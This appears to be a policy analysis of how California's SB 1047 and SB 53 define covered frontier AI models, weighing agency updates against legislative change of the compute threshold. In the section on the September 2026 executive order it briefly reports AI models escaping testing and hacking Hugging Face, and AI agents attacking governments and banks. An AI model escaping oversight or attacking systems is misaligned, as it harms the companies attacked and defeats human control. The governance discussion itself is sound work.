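The business groups that fought the Attorney General's power in 2025 objected that it was too broad and that the Attorney General lacked expertise. Critics can raise the same objections to letting any agency change a legal definition. They can also object that companies cannot plan around a threshold that may change every year, and that officials may loosen it under pressure. SB 1047 is the best text for testing these objections because the legislature passed it in full. Newsom vetoed the bill, so we can test only what it allowed, since nobody knows how the agency would have behaved.

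### Extending the law beyond what legislators intended

Legislators voted for a bill they understood to cover a few very expensive models. An agency gains importance as it regulates more companies, so its officials have a reason to widen the definition, and they can do so without a vote of the legislature. The law could then apply to companies that the legislature never meant to regulate.

Arnold and Bernardo give two examples of what legislators fear. An agency might use a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots, or it might increase the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. SB 1047 would not have let the agency do either. The agency could have changed two compute thresholds, but the duties would still have concerned critical harms, so it could not have used the law to regulate a chatbot for giving bad medical advice. The cost floor would have prevented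 a large expansion, because at October 2026 prices, once the agency had cut the threshold for original training by about half, further cuts would have added no more models.

At the same prices, the agency could have cut the fine-tuning threshold further, to less than a fifth of its initial value, before the $10 million condition became the effective limit. A company that spent $12 million adapting someone else's covered model could then have become a developer under the bill, required to write a safety protocol and pay for a yearly audit. Some legislators who had heard that the bill was aimed at companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars would have called that overreach.

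A lower threshold would also have required cloud companies to check more customers. Section 22604, in AGORA's copy of the bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing resources to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. These checks would have applied even to customers who were training something else.

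The claim about officials' motives is weaker than it sounds, because the final bill gave the agency no fees from developers. Each additional company would have brought it more work but no more money. The power was not unusual either. Inside Global Tech compares it with the discretion that President Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department to adjust the same 10^26 threshold.

### Whether the California Constitution allowed the power

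A company could also have argued that the legislature could not constitutionally give the agency this power. The California Constitution separates the branches of government, and courts have long held that the legislature may not delegate its power to make laws, though it may let an agency fill in the details. In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), the California Supreme Court repeated its test from *Carson*, a 1983 rent control case. Under that test, a delegation is unconstitutional only if the legislature leaves fundamental policy issues to others or fails to give adequate direction for carrying out its policy.

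The modern doctrine owes much to *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), a dispute about firefighters' pay. Residents of Alhambra proposed an ordinance requiring the city to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the City and County of Los Angeles paid theirs. The city council objected that officials in Los Angeles would then be making law for Alhambra. Justice Tobriner, writing for the majority, rejected the argument. He reasoned that Alhambra would make the fundamental decision, to match Los Angeles, by adopting the ordinance, and that the later salary figures would only implement it. Courts should intervene, he wrote, only in the event of a "total abdication" of legislative power.

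In *Kugler*, the court also treated safeguards against abuse as more important than standards written into the law. The California Court of Appeal took the same approach to a power given to a state agency in *Salmon Trollers Marketing Assn. v. Fullerton* (1981). It asked whether the legislature kept control of fundamental policy and whether the procedure protected the people affected.

The best argument against SB 1047's clause comes from an 1892 ruling, which Tobriner quoted, that only the legislature has the power to change a law. But from 2027 the statute would have contained no compute figure for the agency to change. It defined a covered model by a quantity of computing power "determined by the Government Operations Agency", so the agency would have been supplying a number the legislature had asked for, although both supporters and critics described it as changing the definition.

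The legislature had made most of the decision about whom SB 1047 would cover. It chose compute as the measure, set the cost floor, defined the harms and wrote the duties and penalties. A challenger could still have argued that deciding whom a law covers is fundamental policy. But in *Gerawan*, the California Supreme Court upheld a law that left far more to someone outside the legislature. That law let a mediator decide disputed contract terms, including wages, when a farm employer and a union had failed for at least a year to agree on their first contract and certain other conditions were met. The court also relied on its earlier decision upholding a statewide regulation that let union organizers onto farms. A compute threshold resembles that regulation more than it resembles a single contract, because it applies to every developer in the state.

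Whether the bill gave enough direction is an easier question. The lower court in *Gerawan* had struck down the mediation law partly because its list of factors did not tell the mediator what result to aim for. The Supreme Court disagreed, relying on *Birkenfeld*, its decision on rent control in Berkeley. In *Birkenfeld*, the voters had stated a purpose and listed some relevant factors, and the court held that this gave the rent board enough guidance without a formula. SB 1047 also had a purpose and a list of factors, and it explicitly stated the aim that the updated definition had to meet, whereas the court in *Birkenfeld* had to infer a standard of just and reasonable rents.

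SB 1047's clause would therefore almost certainly have survived a court challenge. Even a critical commentary on *Gerawan*, by Schiff, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, describes the court's standard as easy to meet in its title, *Court set incredibly easy standard in agricultural labor dispute case*. The Attorney General's broader power in the July 2025 version of SB 53 was more open to challenge, but the limits in that text would probably have saved it too.

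If a court had struck down SB 1047's update power, the rest of the law would probably have survived, because the bill made its provisions severable. The bill also kept its original definition in force until the agency adopted a regulation, so the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations until the legislature changed it, much as under SB 53 now.

### Challenging a new threshold in court

A company that accepted the agency's power to change the definition could still have challenged a particular threshold. California's Administrative Procedure Act lets any interested person ask a superior court to declare a regulation invalid. As Tobriner noted, an official can only make rules that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to the purposes of the statute. The Act also requires substantial evidence that the regulation is necessary, and substantial compliance with the Act's procedure.

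Three regulations illustrate how such a case might have gone:

- The agency covers any model that passes a hacking test, whatever its training compute. A court strikes this down because the bill authorized only compute thresholds.
- The agency lowers the threshold to 6 × 10^25 operations without any evidence about the risk from models between that number and 10^26. The regulation is vulnerable because the record does not show a need for it.
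- The agency proposes 8 × 10^25 but adopts 6 × 10^25 without giving the public another chance to comment. The regulation is vulnerable on procedure, even if the evidence supports the lower number.

The second regulation would probably have survived a court challenge if the agency had followed a sound procedure and had some evidence that models trained with 7 × 10^25 operations posed a significant risk. Judges defer to agencies on technical choices of this kind and would not have asked whether 7 × 10^25 was a better number than 6 × 10^25. A company could also have waited for the Attorney General to sue and then argued that the regulation was invalid, but it would have risked penalties if it lost.

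People who thought a threshold was too high could have used the same procedure. They could also have asked a court to order the agency to issue an overdue regulation, because the bill required the yearly update, but the court could not have chosen the threshold.

### Planning when the threshold may change every year

Companies commit money to large training runs months in advance, and SB 1047 would have imposed some duties before training began. The agency could have changed the threshold every year, by any amount, so the law might have come to cover a training run that was already under way.

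Suppose that on 1 October 2027, with the threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer starts a six-month training run that will use 8 × 10^25 operations and cost about $150 million. On 1 January 2028, when the run is half finished and has used 4 × 10^25 operations, the threshold falls to 6 × 10^25. The cost condition is clear, because the bill based cost on prices on the day training started. But the bill set no date for judging the compute threshold and had no transition rule, so it is unclear whether the new threshold would apply to this run.

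The developer would probably have escaped the pre-training duties but still had to meet the duties that applied at release. The pre-training duties applied "before beginning to initially train a covered model", and on 1 October the developer was not training one. California courts presume that new rules do not apply to past conduct unless the legislature clearly intended them to, so a court would probably not have held that the developer broke the law by starting without a protocol. But the new threshold would have been in force when the developer released the model in April. Before the release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records of its tests and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

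These later duties depended on the earlier ones. Within 30 days of release, a senior officer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement that assessed, among other things, whether following the safety protocol might fail to prevent critical harm. The yearly audit covered compliance with the whole section, including the pre-training duties. A developer whose model came under the definition partway through training would have had no protocol to assess unless it wrote one during the run. A cautious company would have written one in January, but the bill did not make clear whether it had to.

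California's rulemaking procedure would have reduced the problem. The agency would normally have had to publish its proposal by about the end of August, so the developer in this example would have seen it a month before starting. A developer that started in July would have had no such warning. Most developers would not have been affected either way. Arnold and Bernardo point out that developers' compute use tends to differ by orders of magnitude, so they can usually tell whether a threshold applies to them. A developer planning a run of 10^27 operations would have expected to be covered whether the threshold was 10^26 or 6 × 10^25.

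The objection therefore applies more to a gap in SB 1047's drafting than to agency rulemaking. The bill could have closed that gap for new runs with one sentence applying each new compute threshold only to training that starts after the threshold takes effect. The agency might have been able to put that rule in its regulation, though the bill did not expressly authorize it to.

SB 53 has no transition rule either. If the legislature lowered the threshold without adding one, a developer halfway through a training run would immediately become a frontier developer, because the definition counts the compute a developer "intends to use". This would matter less than under SB 1047 because the transparency report is not due until the model is released.

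### Whether the agency would know enough

Choosing a threshold requires judging which abilities models gain as training compute grows, and how much those abilities would help someone cause mass casualties. Few people know enough to do this, and AI companies pay them well. Without its own experts, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the administration of state government, might choose a poor threshold or rely on advice from the companies it was supposed to regulate.

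SB 1047's main safeguard against a bad definition was the Board of Frontier Models. The board's specialists could have rejected a bad proposal but not written a better one, and the bill gave the agency no expert staff to write it.

The bill also directed most of the evidence to the Attorney General instead of the agency. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, who could demand unredacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports. The agency could not demand these copies, though it could have read the redacted versions that developers had to publish. None of these documents had to state how much compute a model took to train, the figure the agency most needed for setting a threshold. The bill did not specify who would identify the dangerous models whose compute the agency had to consider.

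An agency in that position could have asked companies for the figures during the comment period but could not have made them answer. The objection is therefore partly right about SB 1047, but a power to update the definition need not have these faults. The legislature could have funded technical staff for the agency, given it access to the Attorney General's files, and required developers to report their training compute.

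### Loosening the rule under pressure

An agency can also use its discretion to cover too few models. Companies have more reason to lobby than the public does, because a company that escapes the law saves money and trouble, while each member of the public loses only a little protection. Under SB 1047, companies could have sought a higher threshold without persuading a majority of legislators. The governor appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency and would have controlled a majority of the board's seats, so a governor who wanted a higher threshold could have replaced anyone who opposed it.

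The cost floor did not stop an agency from raising the threshold, and the bill set no upper limit. An agency could in principle have set the threshold so high that the law covered no models.

Under SB 1047, the agency could not lawfully have raised the threshold to exempt models that the evidence showed were dangerous, because the updated definition had to apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. If a developer's own published tests had shown that a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could guide a novice through making a weapon, a court could have struck down a regulation that exempted the model by raising the threshold to 10^27. The agency would also have had to publish its reasons and answer objections, so it could hardly have made the change unnoticed.

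These safeguards work best against a blatant change. If experts disagreed about the risk, a court would probably have deferred to the agency. A lawsuit takes time and needs someone willing to pay for it, and a regulation normally stays in force while the case proceeds. Under pressure, the agency might also have readopted the 10^26 threshold every year even as better training methods made smaller models dangerous, and that would have been hard to challenge in court.

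SB 1047 addressed this objection least well of the four. Giving board members fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, would have reduced the governor's influence over them. The legislature could also have required a new statute for any increase beyond, say, ten times the original threshold. That would have kept the agency from raising the threshold enough to make the law ineffective, but it would also have limited the agency's freedom to drop models that had proved harmless. Moving the decision to the legislature does not remove the pressure, because legislators can be lobbied too. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 were concessions to opponents.

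### Design remedies

Arnold and Bernardo, who say their views are not those of the Institute for Law & AI, recommend six ways to limit the risks of uncertainty, overreach and weak agency capacity. SB 1047 included most of them in some form. SB 53 kept several, but they apply to a review that can only advise the legislature.

| Remedy | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Models that pose a significant risk of critical harm | Models and developers at the frontier; well-resourced large developers |
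| Listed criteria | Three factors | Five matters |
| Fixed review dates | Every year from 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Competent updater with access to experts | A general agency, with approval by an expert board | Department of Technology, with no expert board |
| Capacity for regular and urgent updates | No dedicated funding; emergency regulations under general law | No power to update |
| Notice and comment | On the text of each proposed regulation | Public input, but no required draft to comment on |

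A purpose clause can guard against loosening as well as overreach, depending on its wording. One example in Arnold and Bernardo's comments would let an updated definition cover only models that are among the most advanced in at least one domain or that materially increase a specified risk. Another would tell the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes" pose little or no material risk. SB 1047's clause required the definition to apply to models that posed a significant risk but did not expressly require the agency to remove the rest, so it guarded better against loosening than against coverage that had grown too broad.

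The comments also suggest exemptions for individual models, which neither California bill provides for. A regulator might exempt a model from some duties if, after months of use, it had not contributed to the risk in question, or if people had stopped using it. A state could then drop a harmless older model without raising the threshold for newer ones. For open-source systems, Arnold and Bernardo suggest a higher burden of proof before a regulator can cover them. A legislature worried about lobbying could do the reverse and require stronger evidence to remove models than to add them.

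SB 53 kept the criteria and review dates, but they now guide only the department's advice. The legislature can ignore them when it decides whether to change the definition, so they no longer make the law more predictable.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, and neither gives an agency an express power to change the definition. Comparison charts made before the legislature amended New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act describe the old text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

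The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), fixes the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. Section 1429 authorizes a new office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and to consider further reporting and publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. That is true of what developers may have to disclose, but the office probably cannot change which developers the law covers. It could perhaps issue a rule on how to count operations, but a rule lowering the threshold to 10^25 would contradict the statute.

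From 2028, the New York office must also report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, with "recommended updates to this article, if any". It may therefore recommend changes to any part of the law, whereas California's Department of Technology must review three definitions. But the New York provision includes no aim for the definitions or criteria for judging them, and the office could comply without examining the threshold.

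Unlike SB 1047's agency, New York's office receives the incident reports itself and recovers its costs of administering the law from large developers. If it had express power to change the threshold, it would be better informed and better funded than the agency California once planned to give that power.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also fixes the threshold at 10^26, and its sections on definitions and duties contain no general rulemaking power. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must consult the Attorney General and produce a yearly report with recommended updates, "if any". As in New York, the agency receives incident reports and charges large developers for its costs.

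A separate Illinois bill, HB 4799, would have come closer to California's approach. It would have required the Department of Innovation and Technology to review the definitions and recommend updates, according to *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary from the Illinois General Assembly. The House referred the bill to the Rules Committee in February 2026, the last recorded action.

The Illinois law partly addresses the planning problem that SB 1047 left open. Its yearly audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. If the state lowered its threshold, a newly covered company would have at least 90 days before the audit requirement applied, but the law gives no similar grace period for the developer's other main duties.

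## What can go wrong when only the legislature can change the definition

Under SB 53, the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature passes a bill to change it. The main objection to this arrangement runs as follows:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures pass bills.
2. The legislature has no duty to act on the Department of Technology's yearly report.
3. The threshold will therefore remain in the law after it has stopped marking the frontier.

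The objection holds only if AI changes quickly and legislators do not act promptly on the reports. If AI changed slowly, a late bill would do little harm, and if legislators acted promptly on every report, the law would rarely be more than a year or two behind. SB 53 does not require legislators to act, but they can still do so, so the objection also depends on what they do in practice.

### What a delay costs

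*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. It estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

If the halving time is h months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 × 2^(−t/h) operations after t months. The table applies this formula to the time each way of changing the threshold might take.

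| Time until the threshold changes | 14-month halving | 8-month halving | 5-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a fast urgency statute) | 8.6 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 9 months (an agency regulation) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 12 months (an ordinary statute) | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 24 months (a statute passed a year late) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
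| 60 months (five years without a change) | 5.1 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

Changing the definition by ordinary statute is only slightly worse than changing it by regulation. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the extra three months a statute takes reduce that compute from 4.6 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Five years without a change would reduce it to less than a hundredth of the threshold. Slow procedure is therefore a smaller problem than a legislature that never takes up the question, so the objection's second premise is the stronger one.

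The estimate's data end in 2023, and it is based on predicting text, which is a different skill from helping someone make a weapon. Compute needs may also be falling faster now. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically sped up Anthropic's AI development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Neither measures how fast compute needs are falling, but both are reasons to take the five-month column seriously.

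Falling compute needs don't by themselves put the most advanced models below the threshold. A developer that finds a more efficient method can train the same model with less compute, or use as much as before and get a better model. As long as the leading developers keep building larger models, the models that fall below 10^26 operations will mostly have abilities that the leaders' models had a year or two earlier. Leaving those models out is a serious gap if the law's purpose is to prevent harm, but a smaller one under the aim SB 53 gives the department of covering models at the frontier.

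### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

No complete public list of frontier models exists, and SB 53 doesn't create one. According to the text in AGORA, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report covering the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar matters. This report is the law's main public document, but it need not state how much compute the developer used, the number that determines whether the law applies.

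Outsiders have to estimate how many operations a developer used to train a model. If they know which chips the developer used, they can multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the developer used a third as many chips, or trained for 30 days, the total falls almost exactly to the threshold of 10^26. Such estimates can identify a very large model with some confidence but are unreliable near the threshold.

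The research group Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, projected that between 45 and 148 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval. Both projections assume that earlier patterns of investment and training continue.

These forecasts estimate how many models there would be but do not identify their developers. Judging by their computing budgets, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are among the companies most likely to have models above the threshold in 2026.

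Epoch AI's earlier work shows how hard it is to attribute models to developers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, and estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was above 10^26. It concentrated on large developers, including Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It looked for candidates from lesser-known companies by finding models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to exceed 10^25. It also searched leaderboards that focus on Chinese models.

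Such a search becomes less useful as methods improve, because a newer model may match the old score with far less compute. Epoch AI then needs other information to tell which candidates are above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* acknowledges that its coverage is limited by what companies and researchers make public.

The department could ask companies for better figures, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand them. The department's first report, due by 1 January 2027, may have to recommend a threshold without an exact count of the models above the current one.

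### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once a developer has released it, others can copy it and remove its safeguards, so it matters whether the strongest of these models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Outsiders can check how many parameters such a model has, but the developer may not disclose how much data it used. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token gives the amount of data needed to reach the threshold:

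| Active parameters | Training tokens needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 50 billion | 333 trillion |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 200 billion | 83 trillion |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion |

DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model from December 2024 that would have fallen outside SB 1047, has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. At 4.1-fold growth a year, the rate that Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024, the training compute of such models would reach about 5.5 × 10^25 by December 2026 and pass 10^26 around the middle of 2027.

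On that extrapolation, a strong open-weight model of 2026 could easily fall below the threshold. But a developer with more chips may already have trained a model above it, and the token calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model, though an estimate based on its training data alone would put it below the threshold.

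The legislature could lower the threshold to catch such models. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations would have included the extrapolated model of December 2026, but not one that reached the same ability a year later with half the compute. It would also have included any other foundation model trained with that much compute, even if its abilities were ordinary.

### Routine models above the threshold

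As developers use more compute, unremarkable models will also exceed 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, projects that the number of models newly crossing a fixed threshold will rise every year, while a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The legislature would not need to amend such a relative threshold every year, but a developer would have to know the size of a competitor's largest run to tell whether the law applied.

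If the definition covers too many models because the legislature is slow to raise the computing threshold, SB 53's revenue test reduces the burden on smaller companies. Suppose that in 2029 a company with $20 million in revenue trains a general-purpose assistant with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, far fewer than the leading models then use. The company would have only the lighter duties, and the law would let it put the contents of its transparency report in the model card it would publish anyway.

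The revenue test doesn't help a large company that is behind the frontier, because it measures whether the company can afford the duties rather than whether its models warrant them. If a retailer with $50 billion in revenue trained the same assistant, it would have to write and follow a framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using the model internally. The office would have to handle paperwork about a model that few people had reason to worry about.

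SB 53's definition of a foundation model provides some further protection because it is limited to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A large model built only to forecast the weather would probably fall outside the law even if training it took more than 10^26 operations.

### The models that SB 53 leaves for later

The legislature recognized that its definition could also miss dangerous models. In finding (n), it wrote that "additional legislation" may be needed if models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, come to pose significant catastrophic risk. The finding explains why the heavier parts of the law don't apply to these developers, and why some aren't covered at all, but it doesn't set a test for when their models have reached that level of risk or make anyone responsible for deciding.

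The July 2025 version of the bill would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature on such developers. The enacted law has no equivalent requirement. The Department of Technology could raise the subject, but its review is aimed at the frontier and at developers with ample resources.

Suppose a company with $30 million in revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations that can do everything a model trained with 10^26 could do a year before. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, this would be possible after about 11 months. If the older model could help a novice make a weapon, the new one can too, but the company has no duties under SB 53.

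The state might also be slow to learn that a model below the threshold is dangerous. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 defines those incidents by reference to frontier models, and developers need not report incidents involving other models. A dangerous model could therefore exist for some time without producing the evidence that might persuade the legislature to lower the threshold.

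### The September 2026 executive order

In 2026, before the first annual report was due, California began to reconsider SB 53, its AI safety law. The immediate cause was a series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it.

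On 18 September, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November, 59 days, to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety and security laws. The agency had to consult national experts and cover at least four subjects:

- placing independent auditors inside the offices of large frontier developers;
- independent verification of companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
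- a "kill switch" for frontier models, meaning a way to shut them down;
- a broader definition of the critical safety incidents that companies must report.

The only definition the order mentioned was that of a critical safety incident, which the department's yearly review does not cover. The order did not call for a new definition of a frontier model, mention the yearly review, or propose giving an agency power to change the 10^26 threshold, although the words "at least" left the agency free to raise other subjects.

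Under SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers may injure nobody. Its developer might still have to report the incident under another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers, but that part requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could therefore have had a serious incident without a clear duty to report it. Lowering the compute threshold would not have helped if the model was already well above 10^26 operations.

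### The November report and the definition of a large developer

The agency's 85-page report appeared on 18 November. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, traces it to cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. The summary published by the Governor of California goes beyond the order's four subjects. It proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement (an AI system designing its own successor without human input), in addition to safety standards set by the state and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

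None of the summary's main proposals would change the 10^26 threshold, but the report addressed which companies should have the heavier duties. In statements collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), the auditing nonprofit AVERI agreed that a company with significant spending on AI research and development should count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, listed fixing the scope of existing state laws among the report's proposals.

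This would correct a weakness in the revenue test, under which a well-funded developer that has no customers faces only the lighter duties. The department could have recommended this in its annual report, but the recommendation came from the agency above it, in response to an order from the governor.

Safety standards that change as AI develops would probably require regulations. Andrew Freedman, another supporter quoted in the Governor's collection, expected questions about turning the report into "legislative action and rulemaking". But the state's proposed new powers concern what companies must do, so a regulation on testing would not let an agency decide that a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations was a frontier model.

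The proposals suggest that California's resistance to agency power in 2025 was not a settled principle. Fourteen months after legislators removed the Attorney General's power to update one definition, the governor's administration proposed letting the state shut down a model. Officials were more willing to give agencies discretion once the danger seemed immediate, though they still left the compute threshold to the legislature.

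### What the next governor and legislators have promised

In September, on the day of the executive order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither candidate for governor had committed to firm policies on AI safety. After winning the election and seeing the November report, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature to enact "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". None of these specific commitments includes the definitions, but his promise to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to" could include them.

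Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that Newsom planned a further executive order to let agencies prepare for laws that had not yet passed. Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills drawing on the report. The executive order could shorten the time between passing a law and carrying it out, but it could not change a threshold that the legislature had written into a statute.

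On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Washenko reports that the Assure Act, one of the new proposals, would place outside auditors in major AI companies.

Senator Josh Becker's bill comes closest to the kind of updating that SB 1047 had planned. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies could devote to recursive self-improvement. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, four times as often as thresholds could change under SB 1047. But these limits would restrict how companies use their compute, whereas SB 1047's thresholds determined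 which models the law covered.

### Attention and the annual review

The events of 2026 are evidence against the claim that the legislature will leave the whole law alone. Within four months of OpenAI's request, the governor had ordered a report, the agency had delivered it and legislators had introduced bills. Hashim and colleagues consider the states the best hope for fast action on AI, and thought it very possible that California would pass limits on AI development early in 2027. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and no bill in the December package had yet become law.

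The same events are less reassuring about the threshold. Officials acted because AI agents had hacked companies and alarmed the public, and they concentrated on remedies for that problem. An outdated threshold attracts less attention, because when a developer trains a model with just under 10^26 operations, it doesn't file a report and nothing newsworthy happens. Legislators might therefore correct the threshold only after a model below it causes harm.

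Legislators also have many other things to do. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, was surprised by an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety in connection with California's legislature. If the number is that small, proposals such as a kill switch or a mandatory audit are likely to take up most of their time, leaving little for the definitions. An annual report could counter this by putting the definitions before legislators even in a year without a crisis.

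Whether it will do so is still unknown, because the department's first report was not yet due when these bills appeared. The year was also unusual, with serious incidents, an election for governor and a departing governor whom Johnson describes as widely expected to run for president. A quieter year would be a better test of whether legislators respond to the review itself.

### Reasons to leave the decision with the legislature

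Some people would accept these delays because they think elected representatives should decide whom the state regulates. Companies covered by SB 53 take on legal duties, and large ones may face penalties. Voters can replace legislators who decide badly, but they don't elect agency heads. This argument is strong when the legislature votes on changing the threshold. It is weaker when the legislature does nothing, because the threshold then becomes less accurate without any legislator having to defend it. Requiring legislators to vote on each report would keep the decision with them and make their choice visible, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

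Delay can also prevent mistakes. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53's incident reports are meant to provide evidence for later laws, and a legislature that changed the threshold before reading them could easily choose a worse number. That is a reason to wait for the reports, but not to leave the threshold unchanged once they have arrived.

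*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. SB 53 partly fits that description. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, so their testing methods and safeguards can change without a new statute. But changing the compute threshold does require a new statute, and only developers the definition already covers have to review their frameworks.

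A stable number also helps companies comply. A developer planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations for autumn 2027 can see that it is below the current threshold. If an ordinary statute changed the threshold, the developer would normally have several months to follow the bill and at least a few weeks between enactment and the change taking effect. Companies can get less warning than that, because legislators can change a number late, as they did when they raised SB 53's revenue threshold in September 2025, and an urgency statute can take effect on the day the governor signs it. A legislature that ignores the threshold for years and then changes it after an incident gives companies less chance to plan than one that makes a small correction every year.

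The best argument for leaving the definition to the legislature is that it can make changes no agency could have made under SB 1047. If training compute stops being a useful measure, legislators can replace it. They can add research spending to the revenue test, require developers to disclose their training compute, or create separate duties for smaller companies whose models prove dangerous. They could also pass a law that lets an agency adjust the compute threshold within limits and leaves these other decisions to the legislature.
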